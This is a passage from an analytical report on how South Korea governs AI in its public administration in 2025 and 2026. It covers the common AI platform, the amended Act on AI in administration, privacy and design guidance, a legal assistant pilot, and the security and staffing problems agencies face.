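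There are good arguments for Korea's advisory approach. The guidelines were for public bodies of very different sizes, and the chief AI officer in a small county might also run the website, telephones and printers. Agencies were already struggling with rigid contract rules, and more compulsory steps could take up still more of a one-year project. The OECD lists risk aversion among the obstacles to AI in government, and an official who fears breaking a rule may avoid the technology. Korea's privacy commission chose a principles-based approach for its planned guidance to public institutions because AI and its governance were changing quickly.

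Speed of change is probably the weakest of these arguments, since Japan revised its binding guideline after about a year, much as Korea did with its advisory one. Advice makes most sense for technical choices, such as whether to fine-tune a model or use RAG, where the right answer depends on the task and may soon change. It makes less sense for responsibility, because a duty to name the person in charge of a chatbot, or to report a serious error, would be little work even for a small office and wouldn't need rewriting whenever a better model came out.

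## From Committee guidance to a ministry guide and a law, 2025 to 2026

An amended Act on AI in administration was due to take effect in August 2026, moving Korea towards binding rules of its own. By then the Committee was no longer central to the work.

### The interior ministry takes the lead

President Lee Jae-myung's government took office in June 2025 and that August published 123 national tasks, including making Korea the world's leading AI government. The science ministry got most of the related AI work, but this task went to the interior ministry, as Jeong Sol of the Korea Institute of Public Administration noted soon afterwards. In 2022, a presidential committee had spared both ministries from having to give way to the other. Now the interior ministry had the job outright, and it prepared a draft rule that would turn its Digital Government Innovation Office into an AI Government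 Office.

A new presidential body, the National AI Strategy Committee, followed on 4 September 2025. The law firm Shin & Kim listed the powers it had gained over its predecessor, the National AI Committee, including coordinating AI policy between ministries and checking whether they carry it out. The Committee that wrote the guidelines was a separate body, but Ha Jung-woo, who had chaired its subcommittee on AI and data, became Lee's senior secretary for AI and co-led a task force on the government's computing infrastructure.

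It is unclear whether or when the Committee formally closed, or whether anyone withdrew the second edition. This probably matters little in practice, because the second edition was only advice and the ministry that issued the 2026 guide also approves digital projects across central government. An office planning a chatbot would be unwise to follow the second edition where it differs from the 2026 guide.

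The new arrangement is not obviously simpler than the old one. According to Jung (2026), in *12년만의 업무보고 국무조정실*, the Strategy Committee coordinates AI policy, and a meeting of ministers under the prime minister steers data policy. The Strategy Committee also planned a computing infrastructure unit under the deputy prime minister for science.

### The common AI platform

An agency that followed the first edition had to choose its own cloud and model. The common AI platform is a shared government service that supplies both. The interior ministry and NIA built it in the state's Daegu data centre, in a zone where private companies provide the cloud. Shin (2026), in *공공 AX 기반 행정 혁신 전략*, a brief for Gwacheon's municipal corporation, lists what it contains:

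- AI platforms from Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud
- about 30 generative models
- ten RAG databases of common administrative material
- more than 130,000 items of training data
- shared interfaces through which an agency's own software can call on the models and databases

Officials can also use the platform without building anything. A chat service called the On-AI Lab gives them access to recent models from the government's internal network. A separate work platform, On-AI, helps them draft reports, write up minutes and search for documents. Nine central agencies had adopted On-AI by 21 July 2026, and Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud were competing for the rest, according to Kang (2026), in *공공 업무플랫폼 '온AI' 확산 속도*. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported that 25 agencies had adopted it by 13 October and that the target was 47 by the end of the year. To meet that target, the government had to add 22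 agencies in eleven weeks, after adding 16 in the previous twelve.

The platform mainly replaces separate purchases of models and processors. It also eases an older restriction that made it hard for central agencies on the state's administrative network to use private clouds. Agencies still have to prepare their own documents. Shin describes local public corporations whose files are stored on individual employees' computers, many as PDFs or in HWP, the format of a Korean word processor. Someone has to collect and clean these files before a model can use them to answer questions.

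In August 2026 the government put a second phase worth 6.6 billion won out to tender. It would add newer private models, a link to outside networks and more AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, according to Han Jeong-ho in ZDNet Korea. Newer models would reduce one disadvantage of a closed government system. Agents would make errors more serious, because an official can correct a bad draft before it leaves the office but may not notice a wrong action until later.

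### The 2026 guide

The interior ministry released its guide to adopting and using AI in the public sector, co-written with NIA, on 10 June 2026. The guide is designed as a working manual for agencies that build services on the common AI platform, and it covers five stages: planning, budget, contract, construction and operation. The first edition's procedure had no separate budget stage, and adding one makes sense given the cuts to maintenance funding that Lim and colleagues found. Nam Hyuk-woo of ZDNet Korea reported that the ministry wanted to prepare agencies for the amended Act and stop them from paying for the same infrastructure twice. The ministry held briefings for officials and AI companies in Sejong and Seoul, with demonstrations of services already running on the platform.

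The guide's main technical preference is to try RAG first. The AI service on Government24, the state's portal for certificates and benefits, uses this method. Shin reports that it draws on 22,166 items, including 6,074 types of official application and 14,413 benefits and services. When a new parent asks what help is available, the system rewrites the question for searching and takes account of earlier messages. It then searches the collection, ranks the results by relevance and passes them to the model, which writes an answer with a link to the service.

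RAG lowers hallucination because the model is given the relevant rule and doesn't have to reconstruct one from patterns in its training. The link also lets the reader check the answer. Nam's report presents RAG as a way to prevent hallucination, which is too strong, because the search can fail, the model can misread what it finds, and these risks combine. To use invented figures, if the search found the right passage 95 per cent of the time and the model then read it correctly 97 per cent of the time, only about 92 per cent of answers would be sound. An agency should test the two steps separately, because neither better documents nor a better model would fix both kinds of error.

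RAG systems can miss exceptions to a rule because they usually divide long documents into short passages. If one article of an ordinance grants a benefit and another, several pages later, excludes people who already receive a similar one, the search may find only the first. The answer would then quote a real rule and link to its source, but still mislead the resident. This error is harder to catch than an invented deadline, because an official who follows the link will find the quoted text there.

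### What the amended Act makes binding

The Act on promoting AI and data-based administration appears to extend an older law on data-based administration. The amended version was due to take effect on 28 August 2026, and its central provision is that public bodies use the common AI platform first. By late September the interior ministry was treating the Act as in force. Han Jeong-ho reported that the ministry had called a meeting for 30 September of a council formed under Article 19, to explain what each agency now had to do. The vice-minister chairs the council, whose members are the director-level officials responsible for AI and data in each agency.

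Using the platform first is therefore a legal rule, while the 2026 guide remains advice on how to follow it. The law gives the platform priority, so an agency whose needs it can't meet should still be able to buy elsewhere. How hard that will be depends on which reasons the ministry accepts. If it accepts few, the law will save money but narrow the choice of suppliers, since the platform was first built around the products of two companies. The first edition also favoured private technology, but it let each agency choose the company.

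Local governments may see the rule differently from ministries. Incheon planned to ask at the September meeting for more open competitions that local governments could enter, and for a way to share successful services between regions. A shared platform makes it easier for one city to adopt another's service, provided the adopting city has organized its own documents.

The AI Basic Act, a general law on AI that took effect in January 2026, adds duties that depend on what a system does. As passed in December 2024, the Act classes AI as "high-impact" when public bodies use it for decisions that affect citizens, such as checking who is eligible for a public service. Public bodies that want to use high-impact products must give priority to those whose effects on basic rights have been assessed. The Act also requires providers to tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI, and an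 agency that offers its own chatbot may count as a provider.

Ministries have chief AI officers under the same Act, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's national action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). These officers hold vice-ministerial rank and meet under Lee's senior secretary for AI. Japan's ministries also have chief AI officers. A Korean agency may now have a chief AI officer, an official responsible for AI and data, and a chief privacy officer. Residents who get a wrong answer still need to know which of these officials will deal with it.

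### Consent, disclosure and human choice

On 23 July 2026 the privacy commission published the guidance for public institutions that it had been preparing when the OECD reviewed Korea. The commission's press release (2026) describes ten points to check across three phases: design, development, and operation. The guidelines advise agencies to identify a lawful basis for each purpose when they collect, use or share personal data. Consent is one possible basis, but a welfare office may also process an applicant's income data because a statute requires it to. That basis doesn't automatically cover using the same records to develop a chatbot.

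The commission's recommended safeguards depend on the use. For summaries and simple chatbots, it recommends clear rules on permitted uses and filters on inputs and outputs. When a system combines databases to analyse people or recommend services, the agency should also restrict access and check that it isn't using the data for a new purpose or inferring too much about individuals. The advice is strictest for systems that help select beneficiaries or detect risks, where the agency should examine whether it needs AI at all, keep testing for bias and inaccuracy, and make sure people can object to an automated decision, get an explanation and ask for a review.

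This grading partly supplies the risk procedure that Chang and colleagues found missing from the first edition. Under it, a small change to a system can alter an agency's duties. A welfare chatbot that explains published rules belongs in the lowest category, but it moves up once the city connects it to residents' income records, even if the screen looks the same. For agencies without a privacy expert, the commission runs a help desk that gives legal interpretations and can arrange a review before launch.

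The commission's guidelines concern personal data, but AI can harm people in other ways, for example by wrongly steering them away from a benefit. In September the interior ministry promised an AI impact assessment guideline by December 2026, to prevent violations of citizens' basic rights. The guideline will be less useful if agencies carry out the assessment after signing a contract, because they will then have a strong incentive to find the risks acceptable.

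The ministry's design standards for public AI services are much more specific. The ministry planned to send them to central agencies, local governments and public institutions on 25 November 2026, and they apply first to conversational services. Han Jeong-ho reported that they contain 29 standards with 99 detailed requirements, 80 mandatory and 19 recommended. Their legal force is less clear because the ministry issued them as a guideline.

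At the start of a conversation, the service has to identify itself as AI and explain what it can help with. It should treat everyone fairly and put administrative terms into plain words. In the ministry's example, a user asks for a comparison of housing support for young people. The service explains why it needs to know where the user lives, and the user decides whether to answer. It then shows the benefits and conditions with their sources, and lets the user change the details and see a new result. If something goes wrong, or the user doesn't want to deal with AI, they must be able to get the service another way or ask a human counsellor.

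The choice in that example is narrower than consent in data protection law. Someone can decline to tell the chatbot her district, but that gives her no control over what the agency does with records it already holds. The requirement to let users switch to a counsellor is probably the most valuable, and the most expensive, because it works only if the agency keeps enough counsellors to answer. Keeping that many could become harder to justify. In August the ministry had told the Cabinet that it would offer AI advice on public enquiries around the clock, as Choi Ho reported in the Electronic Times.

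The ministry plans to add accessibility standards, such as keyboard controls, by February 2027. Including them from the start would have been better, since a disabled user who can't operate the screen can't use any of the other choices.

### A legal assistant built in a month

An AI legal assistant for officials is one example of the new approach. The Ministry of Government Legislation, the interior ministry and the science ministry developed it together and opened a trial to all central and local officials on 14 July 2026. Officials can ask legal questions while planning or carrying out policy, and the assistant answers from laws, administrative rules, local ordinances and court judgments. It uses Korean-built models, among others, and is available through the On-AI Lab.

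Development took about a month, according to Shin & Kim, compared with a year for the projects Lim and colleagues studied. But the common AI platform already had a RAG database of legal information, and the Ministry of Government Legislation already had staff who draft and interpret laws, so the month excludes much of the work an ordinary agency would face. A city that wants a similar assistant for its own planning decisions would first have to put years of files into usable form.

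The assistant started with about 60,000 Supreme Court judgments, 240,000 items on laws and administrative rules, and some 50,000 local ordinances. The ordinances came only from Seoul, Incheon, Daejeon, Sejong and Gyeonggi. The developers had planned to add ordinances later in 2026 but included these early for the trial. If an official in Busan asked about a local parking rule in July, the database didn't contain it. A well-designed assistant would report the gap, but a poorly designed one might use RAG to give a confident answer based on Seoul's ordinance.

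The government treats the assistant's answers as material for review, not as final legal judgments. This is right because an official's decision may bind a citizen, though checking the answers uses up some of the time saved. Shin & Kim expect companies and citizens to get faster and more accurate replies from ministries. Faster replies are plausible, but lawyers would need to test whether accuracy improves by grading replies that officials write with and without the assistant.

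### Security, money and staff

Much of the criticism in 2026 concerned the conditions in which agencies were adopting AI. On the night of 26 September 2025, a battery fire at the state's data centre in Daejeon led to the shutdown of 709 government systems, and full recovery took 95 days. In February 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee reported that no system in the state's data centres had a duplicate running at a second site, ready to take over at once. It also said that the agency running the centres had about 300 officials, relied on roughly 1,000 contract workers, and struggled to recruit good specialists because of its pay.

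The Strategy Committee responded with a plan to sort data into three grades. Confidential data would stay in government or public data centres, while sensitive and open data would move to private clouds. The NIS was to produce a guide to the grades by November 2026, which would give agencies a common method for the first step of the first edition's procedure. The plan may well make services more reliable, but the task force behind it included executives from Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud, all of which could gain from it.

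The fire is also relevant to the common AI platform. If dozens of agencies rely on the same platform in Daegu, a failure there could stop AI services across the government, whereas a failure in one agency's own chatbot affects only that agency. The shared platform therefore needs a tested backup more than any single chatbot did.

Security dominated a public-sector AI fair in June 2026, according to Bizhankook's *Enemy of Public AI* (2026). The article cited a leak of personal information and business ideas from a start-up programme run by the Ministry of SMEs and Startups, though it didn't attribute the leak to an AI system. An official of the technology company LG CNS argued that agencies could no longer assume they were safe inside an internal network once AI agents were working there. Others in the industry wanted agencies to be able to trace each question, the model that answered and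 the data it used. These companies sell security products, but the advice on tracing is sound, because without such records an agency can't establish how a wrong answer or a leak happened.

Bae Il-kwon, a director general at the interior ministry, told the fair that the government couldn't build a safety net for AI infrastructure alone and needed private technology combined with public accountability. He was speaking generally, not responding to the leak. The national action plan is more concrete about oversight. It limits the NIS's role in public-sector AI to matters that affect national security, in cooperation with the ministries concerned, and makes its AI security work and budget subject to legal procedures such as reporting to the National Assembly.

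Small bodies face budget and staffing limits. Shin found that local public corporations budget year by year for building systems and struggle to fund their upkeep. They also have fixed staff numbers and can rarely hire a specialist. The brief cites adoption rates of 82.4 per cent among metropolitan and provincial governments and 50.7 per cent among public institutions. It recommends renting AI services, with the common AI platform used for routine work and subscriptions to approved private services for open information or general office tasks.

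Shin also wants a staff member to check every AI-written document or reply against the original source and take final responsibility for it. This rule is clear and probably necessary, but it puts the risk on the employee with the least control over the system. A clerk can check a quoted rule but can't fix a database that omits half the rules. More sensibly, the brief recommends stopping projects in which human checking costs more than the AI saves.

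The government has responded to the shortage of expertise mainly with central support. Choi (2026) reported in *AI 민주정부, 청사진을 넘어 현장으로* that it opened a public AI project support centre in April 2026 and chose 12 projects for early funding. It was also preparing a task force modelled on Britain's Government Digital Service, a central team that builds and oversees online services. Park (2026) argued in *공공 AX-SW시장 윈윈 이끄는 '한국판 GDS' 조직 필요* that the task force should reform the public software market as well as build services quickly, since leading AI companies were releasing new models every two or three months. Agencies that outsource still need skilled officials. Jeong had warned in 2025 that an agency unable to manage its contractors would come to depend on them.
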